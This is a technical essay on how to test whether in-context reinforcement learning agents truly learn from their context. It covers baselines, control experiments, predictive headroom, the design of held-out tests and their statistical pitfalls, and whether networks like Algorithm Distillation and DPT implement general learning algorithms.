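The lower end of the scale matters just as much for detecting learning. The most informative zero point is the best available policy that does not learn, which can score far higher than random actions. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. The potions' effects follow one of 167,424 hidden "chemistries", which stays fixed for ten rounds and then changes. A player who works out the chemistry early can make better stones in the later rounds. The best agent, VMPO, scored 156.2, and an *ideal observer*, which tracks every chemistry still consistent with the evidence, scored 284.4. A simple rule that dips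 stones in random potions until they reach top value scored 145.7 without learning anything. VMPO is 55% of the way to the ideal observer when measured from a score of 0, but only 8% when measured from that rule's score.

Normalisation affects adaptation gain only through the distance between the random and reference scores, because the random score in the numerators cancels when one normalised score is subtracted from another. In a comparison with people, the AdA paper also shows results divided by each group's own maximum, partly because the human players had reported lag. This makes it easier to compare how fast the curves rise, but it removes the difference in how high they get.

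### Controls

The simplest control empties the context before every step and changes nothing else. If the agent does as well in its tenth episode without the record of earlier steps as with it, its score must come from a fixed policy or a revealing observation. If its return falls, the agent depends on having a record but may not be learning from it. AD's network, for example, might act more decisively because a context full of successes looks like the late part of a learning history.

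To test whether an agent learns the task from its record, the experimenter can replace the record with one of the same length and quality from another task. In Dark Room, an agent that uses its record to find the goal should then walk to the wrong square and do worse than with no record. If it does as well as with its own record, the benefit came from something the two tasks share, such as the way the agent moves.

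An agent could also do well by copying the behaviour in its context. Laskin and colleagues tested for this by filling the context with data from the source algorithm at different stages of learning on held-out tasks. The network trained only on expert behaviour improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the data. AD kept improving until it was near-optimal, so copying can't account for its final return.

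Masking, shuffling or reversing the rewards tests whether they guide the improvement. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to language models that read their own past attempts and rewards. The tasks were a text-based science game and two sets of programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests the program passed. As attempts accumulated, the models did better than they did with no context, but they did nearly as well when the rewards were reversed, random or missing.

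In that experiment, changing a reward could also change later attempts, and so the rest of the record. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second one, in which every condition used the same five attempts and only the reward labels differed. Across 360 pairings of six models with programming problems, the record failed to help in 213. In another 133 it helped, but true rewards did no better than at least one of the two kinds of false reward, random and reversed. True rewards beat both in only 14. Ties counted against true rewards. If rewards had no effect and ties never happened, true rewards would still beat both kinds of false reward in about a third of cases by luck, so ties must have been common among the 147 pairings where the record helped. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with learning driven mainly by reward. Corrupting the attempts also did little harm, whereas a record irrelevant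 to the task did hurt performance.

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that a language model's performance dropped when all the rewards in its context were 0. This control is not equivalent to removing the rewards, because a reward of 0 marks an attempt as failed, whereas a missing reward gives no information. Neither control shows whether the agent learns about anything other than reward. An agent could learn a layout from its own movements even with every reward masked. In the navigation experiments of *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer built an internal map of its surroundings from the context. When the rewards were present, the rewarded location was sometimes further from the others on this map.

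Comparing an agent with one that is told the environment's parameters shows how much there was to gain from learning them. If the informed agent does no better, the test reveals little about learning. When Wang and colleagues gave VMPO the chemistry as an extra input, in a version of Alchemy without graphics, its score rose almost to that of the ideal observer, so it could plan well enough to use the knowledge. Without that input, VMPO's own actions still revealed the chemistry, but it used as many potions in the tenth round as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer in the tenth. In the full 3D game, being told the chemistry helped much less until the agent also received a symbolic description of what was on the table, so much of the difficulty there lay in connecting the chemistry with what the agent saw.

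The last control is a standard algorithm that starts from scratch on the test task. If it improves as quickly as the pretrained agent, pretraining has not sped up learning. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes this control and an agent with ordinary multi-task training. On some unseen Atari games, a version of PEARL began clearly above random, but so did the multi-task agent, so the advantage came from the variety of training games. PEARL then failed to adapt as its record grew, and training from scratch was competitive on every game.

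This comparison is only fair if both learners have the same amount of experience. AD needed much less experience than its source algorithm, but Laskin and colleagues attribute that gain to the source algorithm's many parallel copies. The experience of every copy counted towards the source's total, while AD learned from each copy's history separately. They also trained AD on every tenth episode from a source algorithm with a single copy. AD again learned faster than the source, as might be expected when its training data left out nine of every ten episodes.

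### How much is left to infer?

Training an agent that knows the environment parameters is expensive, and the result depends on how well training went. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose a check on the environment itself. (The "context" in their title means the environment parameters.) In the October 2026 study, they ask how much better one could predict the next state by knowing the hidden parameters, if one already knew the current state and action. They call this quantity *predictive headroom*:

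$$I(e; s' \mid s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(T_e(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\bar{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $e$ stands for the environment parameters, $s'$ for the next state and $T_e$ for the transition function under $e$. $\bar{T}$ is the average of the transition functions, weighted by the probability of each $e$ given that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the extra prediction loss, in nats, from using this average when $T_e$ is the true transition function. Raising the probability assigned to the actual next state from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats.

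Yin and colleagues' quantity concerns what a network uses, whereas headroom is about how much remains for it to find out about the environment. In this setting, headroom is also an upper limit on how much the agent's history can improve its one-step predictions, because the history adds nothing once the parameters are known. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), on models that predict what a computer screen will show next, measures history's contribution directly as $I(H_t; O_{t+1} \mid O_t, A_t)$, where $H_t$ is the history and $O_t$ and $A_t$ are the current observation and action.

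Smirnov and colleagues used three environments:

- *Wind* is an empty grid world in which a hidden wind may push the agent one square along each axis after every action. The direction and strength of the wind are fixed for the episode.
- *Resistance* uses the same grid, but each action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9.
- *Point-Mass-Attractor* has a moving point drawn towards one of four hidden corners. The agent observes its position and velocity.

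They ran 5,000 episodes in each setting with random actions and calculated three versions of the measure. The first weights a fixed set of states and actions equally and treats all parameters as equally plausible. The second uses the states the agent visited but still treats all parameters as equally plausible. The third is the headroom itself, which also accounts for how being in a state changes which parameters are plausible.

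| Environment | Fixed states | Visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Wind, knowing the wind would help a great deal at a typical square, but in practice the advantage falls from 0.871 to 0.077. The drop from 0.871 to 0.620 happens because an agent pinned against the downwind wall can't drift any further, however strong the wind is. The larger drop, from 0.620 to 0.077, happens because the agent's position already shows which way the wind has been blowing. A network with no record of earlier steps could therefore predict the next step nearly as well as one that knew the wind exactly, even though every episode has a different wind.

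Resistance has low headroom for another reason. Seeing whether one action fails gives only about 0.15 nats of information about the failure rate. Of the seven actions, only turning left, turning right and moving forward do anything in an empty room, and on average a sixth of forward moves run into a wall. An average of 2.83 of the seven actions can therefore reveal a failure, which reduces the information to 0.15 × 2.83/7, or about 0.062 nats. This matches the reported figure for fixed states.

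If the state holds the evidence, resetting the state should restore the headroom. In a separate set of runs, headroom in Wind was 0.078 nats without resets. Moving the agent to a random position and direction every 10 steps raised it to 0.411, and moving it every 2 steps raised it to 0.723, with the wind unchanged throughout the episode. In Attractor, resetting both position and velocity every 10 steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473. Resetting only the position raised it to 0.143, because the velocity still showed which way the point had been pulled. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory in the state.

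All the data came from random actions. A trained agent would visit other states, and its choice of action might reveal what it had inferred, so its headroom needs to be measured separately. Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or compare returns. They also had the exact transition functions of three artificial environments, which nobody has for a physical robot. They measured prediction one step ahead, while an agent that plans may need to know what happens in states it has rarely visited.

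Headroom also does not measure how useful the information is. In Dark Room it is exactly zero because the goal does not affect how the agent moves, yet an agent that cannot infer the goal does badly. If the reward were also predicted, knowing the goal would improve prediction by about 0.067 nats per step for an agent moving at random with 81 equally likely goals. This is less than the 0.077 in Wind, even though knowing the goal made the difference between a return of 8 and one of 16 in the two-episode example.

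## How held-out tests are built, and what each can show

A good score on held-out tasks shows that an agent can handle the difference the experimenter introduced between training and test. This difference varies widely across published tests and is often not apparent from the average score.

### Goals near the centre, then near the walls

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent might reach the usual held-out goals in Dark Room by interpolating between policies it learned for surrounding training goals. They therefore put most training goals near the centre, where the agent starts, and most test goals near the walls.

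Their 9 by 9 room also contains obstacles (25 in their example), and the agent can't see them or the goal. Each step onto an obstacle costs 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent also receives a budget, which is the maximum total cost allowed in one episode. During pretraining, the probability that a square at distance $d$ from the centre holds the goal is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$, and at test it is proportional to $e^{\alpha d}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Obstacles follow the same rule.

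Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions stop overlapping as $\alpha$ grows without limit. At 0.5 they still overlap a good deal. By the formula, 18% of training goals and 62% of test goals lie against a wall, where an even spread would put 40%. The corners gain the most, and even they are only 9.6 times as probable at test as in training. For the goal alone, then, this is a density shift, and the agent could have practised on every test goal. Whole layouts are another matter, because the ratios multiply across 25 obstacles, and a layout with most of its obstacles at the walls can be millions of times rarer in pretraining than at test. (The proof in the appendix squares the distance. With that version, 94% of test goals would be in the four corners, where training goals practically never occur.)

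The agent, SCARED, learns by reinforcement learning with a penalty on episodes that exceed the budget. Its return rose and its cost fell as the record grew. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on 100 test layouts of this kind, SCARED had an average return of 0.62 and an average cost of 1.66. It therefore reached the goal in about 62% of episodes, counting early ones in which it was still searching. Adding a "shield", which makes actions less likely if they are predicted to exceed the budget, raised the return to 0.90 and cut the cost to 0.87. These averages cover budgets from 1 to 15. With a budget near 1, the shielded agent's total return over the test exceeded 40, while SCARED's stayed below 10.

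An agent's return can improve without its cost improving. A safety-conscious version of AD improved on both in the grid, though more slowly than SCARED. In a continuous version of the environment with simulated robots, its return rose but its cost did not fall, so it was evidently getting better at finding goals but not at avoiding obstacles.

Passing this test is decent evidence that an agent can use its record in layouts that were rare in pretraining, but not that it would search a region where it had never encountered a goal. A poor score is harder to interpret, because even a perfect searcher takes longer to find a goal by the wall. The difficulty of a shift also can't be judged from its label alone. The shield's only clear loss of return, from 252.75 to 154.26, came on a simulated running robot whose test speeds were within the training range.

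### Unfamiliar cooks

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AD and DPT with teammates absent from their training. Its benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses Overcooked-V2, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and each sees only the 5-by-5 grid of squares around it. The pair receives a reward of 20 for a correct delivery and −20 for a wrong one. The result of an agent's action depends partly on what its teammate does, so from the agent's point of view a new teammate changes the environment's dynamics.

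The pretraining data came from agents learning to play with 80 teammates that had themselves learned by reinforcement learning. All the test teammates follow hand-written rules, so this is a support shift. They belong to four families, with five variants of each:

- H1 follows the recipe but contributes little by itself;
- H2 keeps mostly to its own territory;
- H3 takes one role on an assembly line;
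- H4 does whatever looks most useful and can cook alone.

One set of tests uses six familiar kitchens. Another uses two new kitchens, so that the layout and the teammate change together. Over the familiar kitchens, AD averaged 8.1, DPT 7.4 and an agent acting at random 7.4. Over the new ones the averages were 2.6, 6.9 and 8.0. Returns for three of the kitchens show what lies behind these numbers:

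| Teammate | Ring: DPT | Ring: random | Wide: DPT | Wide: random | Cramped (new): DPT | Cramped (new): random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −23.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| H2 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| H3 | 12.0 | 10.4 | −19.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| H4 | 40.0 | 38.8 | −9.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| **Average** | 13.0 | 11.6 | −15.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

DPT tied with random play overall in the six familiar kitchens because it did much worse than random play in one of them, the wide kitchen (called "test wide" in the benchmark). It did better than random play in the other five, sometimes by very little, averaging 12.0 to random play's 8.9.

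But the 12.0 isn't a sign of learning either. In four of the kitchens, AD and DPT have identical averages, and most of each average comes from H4. A random partner collects between 35 and 40 with H4 in those kitchens, so most of the score measures how well H4 cooks.

The learning curves are better evidence. Jing and colleagues ran 100 episodes with each teammate and found almost no improvement between the first 20 and the last 20. Larger networks, longer contexts and a training objective that maximises return directly did not change this. Letting the agent read the teammate's actions had mixed effects. With H1 in the wide kitchen, it raised AD's return from −18.0 to −2.2, but DPT's only from −23.4 to −14.5, still well below random play's return of zero.

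They conclude that these models fail to infer who their partner is. It seems well supported that the agents don't adapt in this game, but the reason is less clear, particularly in the new kitchens, where both the teammate and the layout changed. In the cramped kitchen, the pot and the serving area have swapped ends compared with the training version. H4 earned 17.9 next to a random partner and 2.3 next to DPT, so DPT hindered H4, perhaps because habits from the old layout put it in the way. Pairing H4 with DPT in the original kitchen, and a familiar teammate with DPT in the new one, would separate the effect of the teammate from that of the layout.

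A rising curve with H1 or H2 would be strong evidence of learning about a partner, since neither teammate can succeed alone. It would also help to know the highest return possible with each teammate. A return of 0 with H1 would suggest a failure to adapt if an ordinary algorithm trained with that teammate reaches 40, but if that algorithm also gets 0, a higher return may not be possible with H1.

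### Outlying cars

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, chose their test tasks by how unusual they were. They used an isolation forest to score about 500 cars in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 on features including mass, dimensions and drive type. This algorithm rates an item as more anomalous when it takes fewer random cuts to separate it from the rest. They trained on the most ordinary 80% of cars and tested on the other 20%, roughly 100. This is a support shift, though an unusual car might have extreme values or just a rare combination of common ones.

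SPARC trains two policies together. The first receives the car's specifications and compresses them into a short code. The second receives the last 50 pairs of observations and actions, and learns to reproduce that code from them. Only the second policy drives at test time. Its history contains no rewards, so it can infer how a car handles but not what it should be doing. SPARC is therefore closely related to in-context reinforcement learning, but not strictly an example of it.

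The main score divides the agent's lap time by that of the game's built-in driver, and a car that fails to finish counts as 2.0. The last column below removes the failures by arithmetic. These are the results for outlying cars on the Grand Valley track:

| Agent | Information at test | Cars that finished | Score | Score on finished laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Current observation | 95.2% | 1.064 | 1.016 |
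| History input | Plus history | 92.6% | 1.083 | 1.009 |
| RMA | Plus history | 97.1% | 1.056 | 1.028 |
| SPARC | Plus history | 98.1% | 1.049 | 1.030 |
| Oracle | Plus car specifications | 90.9% | 1.135 | 1.049 |

(RMA is an earlier method that trains the two policies one after the other.)

The agent with no history finished in 95% of the outlying cars and SPARC in about 98%, so most of SPARC's success can be explained without adaptation. On a dirt-and-tarmac track, the agent with no history finished in every outlying car and was slightly faster than SPARC, so that track hardly tests adaptation.

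SPARC's better score at Grand Valley also comes entirely from finishing more often. Its completed laps were slower than the observation-only agent's, although they included laps in cars that the other agent may have been unable to drive. If a failure had counted as 1.4 instead of 2.0, the observation-only agent would have had the better score. On the long Nürburgring track, SPARC beat the history-input agent by 1.1199 to 1.1204, and a failure penalty of 1.95 would have reversed the order. Readers can check this because Grooten and colleagues report completion rates beside the lap times and warn that the times alone are biased.

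The oracle, which is told the environment parameters, was the fastest agent with ordinary cars on all three tracks. On two of those tracks, however, it finished in fewer of the outlying cars than any other agent. An oracle gives an upper limit on performance only when the parameters are familiar, because unusual values are themselves an unfamiliar input.

Two further tests avoid some of these problems. In one, Grooten and colleagues varied the power and mass of a single car between 75% and 125% of normal in training, then tested on a grid from 50% to 150%. SPARC finished in all but one of the settings outside the training range. The grid also shows where an agent fails. RMA, for instance, failed mostly with light cars that had powerful engines. The other test used a physics change that the game's developers made in an update, which is attractive because the experimenters did not choose it.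 Without retraining, SPARC failed with fewer than 5% of the outlying cars and the oracle with around 10%.

### Five task types and many seeds

ML45, part of the Meta-World set of robot-arm tasks, trains an agent on 45 types of task and tests it on five others: picking an object from a bin, closing a box, inserting an object into a hole, locking a door and unlocking one. The arm and its controls stay the same, but the objects and the rewards are new. This is a more ambitious shift than moving a goal square, so a pass would be more interesting. The weakness is that there are only five test tasks.

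Take a hypothetical agent that succeeds in 95%, 80%, 40%, 5% and 0% of its attempts at the five types. Its mean is 44%, and the standard deviation between types is 43 points. If the five were a random sample from some larger class of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the mean over that class would be

$$0.44 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.43}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.44 \pm 0.53$$

where 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample of five. The interval runs from below zero to 97%, so the result is compatible with nearly any level of ability. Even an agent that mastered all five would leave an interval of 48% to 100% for the share of such tasks it could master. And these intervals are generous, because people chose the five tasks, and locking a door has a lot in common with unlocking it.

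It is easy to make this uncertainty vanish by counting the wrong thing. Researchers normally train the same network several times with different random seeds, which set its starting weights and other chance elements of training. Ten seeds on five task types give 50 scores. If the ten scores for each type are nearly equal, treating all 50 as independent shrinks the interval to between 33% and 55%. The variance of the mean really has three parts:

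$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{TS}$$

for $T$ tasks and $S$ seeds. The $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much scores vary between tasks, between seeds, and for all other reasons. More seeds reduce the last two parts and leave $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}/T$ exactly where it was.

Which variation matters depends on the claim. The number of seeds is the relevant sample size for whether an agent can do these five tasks, but a claim that it generalises to new manipulation tasks rests on a sample of five. Papers mix up these kinds of variation in their error bars. SPARC's error bars show variation between three trained networks, not between cars. ICRL4AHT's show variation between the five variants of a teammate family, but in several kitchens all five variants of the H4 family gave exactly 40.0, so they amount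 to little more than one test repeated.

With the same spread between tasks, it would take about 70 tasks to get an interval of plus or minus 10 points. The safe-ICRL tests and SPARC have roughly 100 tasks each, and generated collections such as XLand can supply far more. But testing on a hundred layouts drawn from one rule reduces uncertainty only about performance on layouts from that rule.

### Settings chosen on the test, and tests nobody could pass

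An experimenter who tries many settings and reports the best test score will overstate performance. If 20 settings are equally good, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 will look about 9 points better than it is. Using test scores to choose when to stop training has the same effect. Grooten and colleagues avoided this by selecting checkpoints, the saved versions of a network, on three environment settings from inside the training range. But the best checkpoint on familiar cars may not be the best on unfamiliar ones. A separate validation shift addresses this by using some tasks outside the training distribution for tuning and leaving others untouched until the end.

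A test can also make a perfect score impossible. In a 13 by 13 room with 20 steps per episode, an agent has 100 steps over five episodes, so it can visit at most 100 of the 168 squares other than its starting point. If the goal is equally likely to be on any of the 168, no agent that has to search for it can find it more than 60% of the time, and a score of 55% would be close to the best possible. An agent that already knew the goal's position would score 100%, so scores should be compared with a perfect searcher's instead. For a grid, researchers can usually calculate that score by hand before training anything.

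### A protocol for a grid world

A small environment can avoid these problems. One example is the same 13 by 13 room, with the agent starting in the centre, but with 40 steps per episode and ten episodes per goal. The eight squares around the centre form ring 1, the 16 around those form ring 2, and so on out to ring 6 at the walls. The agent can walk anywhere during pretraining, so no position is a new input, and only the reward's location differs in testing.

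| Goals | Number | Use | Best possible return | Nearest-training-task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings 1–3, random three-quarters | 36 | Pretraining | 35–40 | Same as best |
| Rings 1–3, the rest | 12 | Test | 35–40 | 0 or 1 |
| Ring 4 | 32 | Validation | 33–37 | 0 |
| Ring 5 | 40 | Test | 31–36 | 0 |
| Ring 6 | 48 | Test | 29–35 | 0 |

Test designers can check that the test is possible by counting the squares an agent can search. An agent can search outward in a spiral and resume in each episode where it left off. Even with the longest possible walk back to that point, it covers at least 40, 35, 33, 31 and 29 new squares in the first five episodes, enough to cover all 168 squares in the room. A perfect searcher has therefore always found the goal by the end of episode 5, so episodes 6 to 10 can measure whether the agent exploits what it found.

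The **nearest-training-task baseline** is the most an agent could earn on a test goal by treating it as one of the training tasks. To calculate it, researchers run the optimal policy for every training goal on the test goal and keep the best return. Here the baseline is at most 1, which it reaches when the path to a training goal happens to cross the test goal. For a robot tested on running speeds between its training speeds, the baseline would be close to the optimum, so a high score would be much weaker evidence of generalization.

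A second baseline worth adding is a searcher that covers only rings 1 to 3. It would score perfectly on the 12 inner test goals and 0 on all goals farther out, so only the test goals in rings 5 and 6 would show that an agent searches this way.

The experimenter tunes only on ring 4, choosing the network size, context length and stopping point there in as many attempts as necessary, then fixes these settings and tests once on rings 5 and 6. If the results prompt a change of settings, rings 5 and 6 become validation data and the next claim needs a new test. Because ring 4 lies in the same direction as the test rings, success would support a claim about goals farther out, but not about altered controls or a teammate.

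Researchers should train with at least five seeds and test each network on all 100 test goals. No goals in this room are left unsampled, so the remaining uncertainty about the average comes from the seeds and from chance in the agent's actions. They should divide each return by the best possible return for that goal, plot the ten episodes separately for each ring, and publish a map of the room with the final score on every square. They should also publish the controls that replace or empty the record.

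The map is most useful when the average is middling. Suppose the agent averages 50% on ring 6. If it scores about 50% on every square, it probably searches everywhere but slowly, or forgets what it has found. If it scores 100% along two walls and 0% along the other two, it has a blind spot that more episodes may never fix.

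## Does success on new tasks show a general learning algorithm?

It is tempting to conclude from a good score on a well-built held-out test that pretraining has put a general learning algorithm into the network. The argument for this has two premises:

1. The agent succeeds on tasks that were absent from its pretraining.
2. Only a general learning algorithm could succeed on such tasks.

If both are true, the agent has learned a general learning algorithm, meaning one that works across a broad class of tasks regardless of which ones the network trained on. UCB is general for bandits because it works no matter which levers give reward. Q-learning, which estimates future reward for every action in every state, is general for Markov decision processes with few enough states and actions to list in a table.

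Experiments can establish the first premise. The second is much harder to defend, and the tests of Algorithm Distillation (AD) show why.

### What Algorithm Distillation achieved

Laskin and colleagues tested five trained networks in each of their navigation environments, with 20 runs per network. AD matched RL², which had been trained for a billion steps, in all the grid environments, including a harder 17-by-17 Dark Room where the goal gives a reward only once. In Watermaze, a 3D environment where the agent sees only images and must find a hidden platform, AD came within 13% of RL².

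It is unclear how new the test tasks were, because the paper mentions held-out tasks but doesn't report how many of the 81 Dark Room goals were held out. If the 2,000 Dark Room histories covered the whole room, there would be about 25 per goal.

Dark Key-to-Door, the version with an invisible key and door, is a clearer case. Fewer than 2,000 of its 81² = 6,561 tasks appeared in training, and AD was near-optimal on test tasks that were mostly unseen. But 2,000 random tasks would use each square about 25 times as the key and about 25 times as the door. An unseen task was therefore a new pairing of two familiar locations, and Laskin and colleagues call this in-distribution generalisation.

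They also varied the number of training tasks. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve at all on the test tasks. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved somewhat over 300 episodes but still performed poorly, and the best networks had trained on 1,212 and 2,424. Since 151 random tasks would already place the key on about 69 of the 81 squares, familiarity with most of the locations evidently wasn't enough, and the network needed many examples before it learned something that carried over to new pairs.

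### A rule that solves Dark Room

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic pointed out that the agent could be carrying over a very simple rule to new tasks. If the record contains a reward, the agent walks to the square where it received the reward, and otherwise it wanders. This rule handles every goal in Dark Room without estimating value or planning, and Key-to-Door takes little more than applying the rule twice.

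I think this objection defeats the second premise for Dark Room. Once the agent has found the goal, the best policy is to go straight back to it, so a perfect general learner would behave like an agent that had only learned to return to the goal. A high score there can't distinguish them.

The failure of expert distillation doesn't help either, because data without any searching gave that network no opportunity to learn even the simple rule.

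One of AD's results does count against the simplest version of the rule. Given part of a source algorithm's history, AD kept improving over further episodes, and it improved faster when the recorded policy was better. A history from halfway through training already contains rewards, so an agent that only returned to them should have been near its ceiling immediately. The critic had allowed for this by supposing that the network also matches the skill level in its record, so it performs poorly after poor episodes. That is plausible for a network trained to predict a learner's next action, but it makes the objection harder to refute, since some mixture of the two behaviors would fit almost any learning curve.

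Moeini and colleagues' survey reports another alternative to general learning, the hypothesis that earlier agents such as RL² relied on *task identification*. On this hypothesis, the network works out which pretraining tasks the present one resembles, then acts as if it were one of those. Strict task identification can't explain success on a held-out goal in Dark Room, because an agent that walked to the nearest training goal would earn at most 1 per episode. The critic's rule can explain it, because the rule takes the goal's location from the record. The agent assumes that the task is a room with one fixed goal and learns only where the goal is. We can call this a *family rule*, since it works throughout one environment family and there is no reason to expect it to work outside that family.

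### The bandit with the even levers

The best reply to the objection is AD's bandit experiment, which Laskin and colleagues designed to be out of distribution. The agent has ten levers and 100 pulls. In training, the odd-numbered levers were better "95% of the time", and in testing the even-numbered ones were. A policy tuned to the training bandits would favor the wrong levers. AD, trained on UCB's histories, did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed bandits. RL² did well on bandits like those in training but not on the reversed ones, and expert distillation did poorly on both.

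How impressive this is depends on what "95% of the time" means, which neither the main text nor the appendices make clear. It could mean that 95% of training bandits favour odd levers and 5% favour even ones. AD would then have trained on some bandits of the test type, about 100 in every 2,000. Such bandits would have been 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common at test, which is a density shift. But the figure could also mean that odd levers produce 95% of the rewards in every training bandit. In that case, no training bandit would have favoured even levers, and the test would have been a support shift.

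The choice of source algorithm matters under both readings. UCB pulls the lever with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward from lever $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, $t$ is the total number of pulls and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for levers the agent has rarely tried. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a lever is odd or even. Even in a bandit that favours odd levers, UCB tries the even ones and drops them only because they pay badly. The training data therefore contain many examples of how to respond to rewards from every lever, and a network that imitates them accurately has no reason to prefer odd ones.

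RL² trains for reward, which gives the agent a reason to use information about its current task when doing so increases reward. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which is about training language models with reinforcement learning, analyses this incentive in a very small problem. An agent sees whether the rewards for two actions are (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6) and then picks one. If the first pair occurs 95% of the time, an agent that always picks the first action gets an average reward of 0.59, while one that uses the information gets 0.60. Training therefore rewards using the information by only 0.01. If the frequencies are then reversed, the agent that always picks the first action averages 0.41. The paper proves that sufficiently balanced training tasks lead to a policy that uses the information, whereas unbalanced ones lead to a fixed preference for an action and poor generalisation.

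So comparing AD with RL² partly means comparing an unbiased teacher with an incentive to favor the levers that usually pay. AD's success is still evidence that it learned a rule for bandits that doesn't depend on which levers usually pay. Such a rule is most of what there is to learn about bandits. But a bandit has only one state, so the result gives no evidence about whether AD can work out how present actions affect later states, which is what makes reinforcement learning difficult in general.

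Moeini and colleagues call this bandit result the field's first "remarkable" out-of-distribution generalisation. I find that hard to accept while the 95% remains ambiguous. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the task-identification hypothesis about earlier agents, because Moeini and colleagues cite no experiment that rules out task identification, or a family rule, in most of the later agents they credit with learning.

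### What a trained network computes

If behaviour leaves the question open, we can look inside the network. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, provide the clearest positive case. They studied a transformer block with linear attention, a simplified version of the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. They proved that suitable weights make it carry out SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of future reward after each step:

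$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Liang and Lai then trained such networks to mimic a teacher on randomly generated decision processes. The trained weights had the same structure as those in the proof, and the networks performed well in decision processes that were not used in training.

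This is much better evidence than a test score, because random decision processes have no fixed map or single goal for a family rule to exploit. But the network was very simple, and its training procedure aimed directly at a known algorithm. The proof that training finds the right weights assumes that training starts near them and uses sufficiently varied tasks. The result shows that a transformer can contain a general algorithm, and that some kinds of training lead to one. AD and DPT receive only actions as targets, so they could learn something else.

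*From Memories to Maps* examines a three-layer transformer pretrained in the manner of DPT on two families of environments. One is a set of 5 by 5 rooms in which the agent sees each square as a list of random numbers that changes from task to task. The other is a set of branching mazes with up to 127 positions and a reward at the end of one branch. Deployment is offline in both, so the network never has to explore for itself.

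The network's behaviour looked a lot like planning. Given a record with a single reward, it usually went almost directly to the goal in a new room. Two versions of Q-learning did worse with the same record, even after training on it until they stopped improving. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

The study then looked for signs of two familiar kinds of algorithm, value-based learning and planning. A value-based learner should represent how much reward it expects from each position. In the mazes, a simple decoder could recover this expected reward from the network's activations only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too close to guide the agent through the maze. A planner should use records of the steps between its position and the goal when it decides. The network instead relied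 on records from near its position and near the goal, and it still made correct decisions with the intermediate records hidden.

The network used a different method for each family. In the rooms, it arranged the squares on an internal map, calculated the angle from its position to the goal, and moved in that direction. In the mazes, it marked the recorded steps that lay on the route from the entrance to the reward. If it was on that route, it used the marked steps to choose left or right. Otherwise, it went back towards the entrance. Going back is correct at 120 of the 127 positions in the full maze, because only six positions require a left or right turn and the goal requires staying put.

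Both are family rules, though much more elaborate than "return to the last reward". They also suggest where the network would fail. The angle to the goal is a poor guide if a wall stands in the way, and going back towards the entrance makes no sense in an environment that has no entrance. The published tests don't include such cases. The squares had new random numbers in every test room, which is demanding for the network, but only two of the 25 squares served as test goals.

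I'm less convinced by the study's claim that the strategy lies outside standard reinforcement learning. In the mazes, the network marked the route before making its decision, by working outwards from the reward through the recorded steps. This resembles a backward search from the goal, which the tests of decision-time planning would miss because it happens in advance. The analysis covers only the best of five trained networks for each family, so other training runs may have produced other strategies. Still, earlier researchers had inferred planning from the behaviour of similar agents, and this network behaved similarly without the planning steps they would have expected.

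### Is DPT a posterior sampler?

In theory, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer should learn to perform *posterior sampling* if it has unlimited pretraining data and a sufficiently flexible network. A posterior sampler keeps a probability for each task it might be facing and updates these probabilities from the record by Bayes' rule. To act, it draws one task at random according to the probabilities and does what would be best in that task. In bandits, this method is called Thompson sampling.

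Posterior sampling is a principled way to explore, but it is also close to a probabilistic form of task identification. A task that starts with probability zero stays at zero after any amount of evidence. If all the pretraining goals were in the left half of Dark Room, an exact posterior sampler would never conclude that the goal was on the right.

There was already a hint that DPT does more than this theory promises. Lee and colleagues pretrained it on levers whose rewards varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and it also worked on levers that paid only 0 or 1. (The change is fairly mild, since a lever's average reward is a good guide in both cases.)

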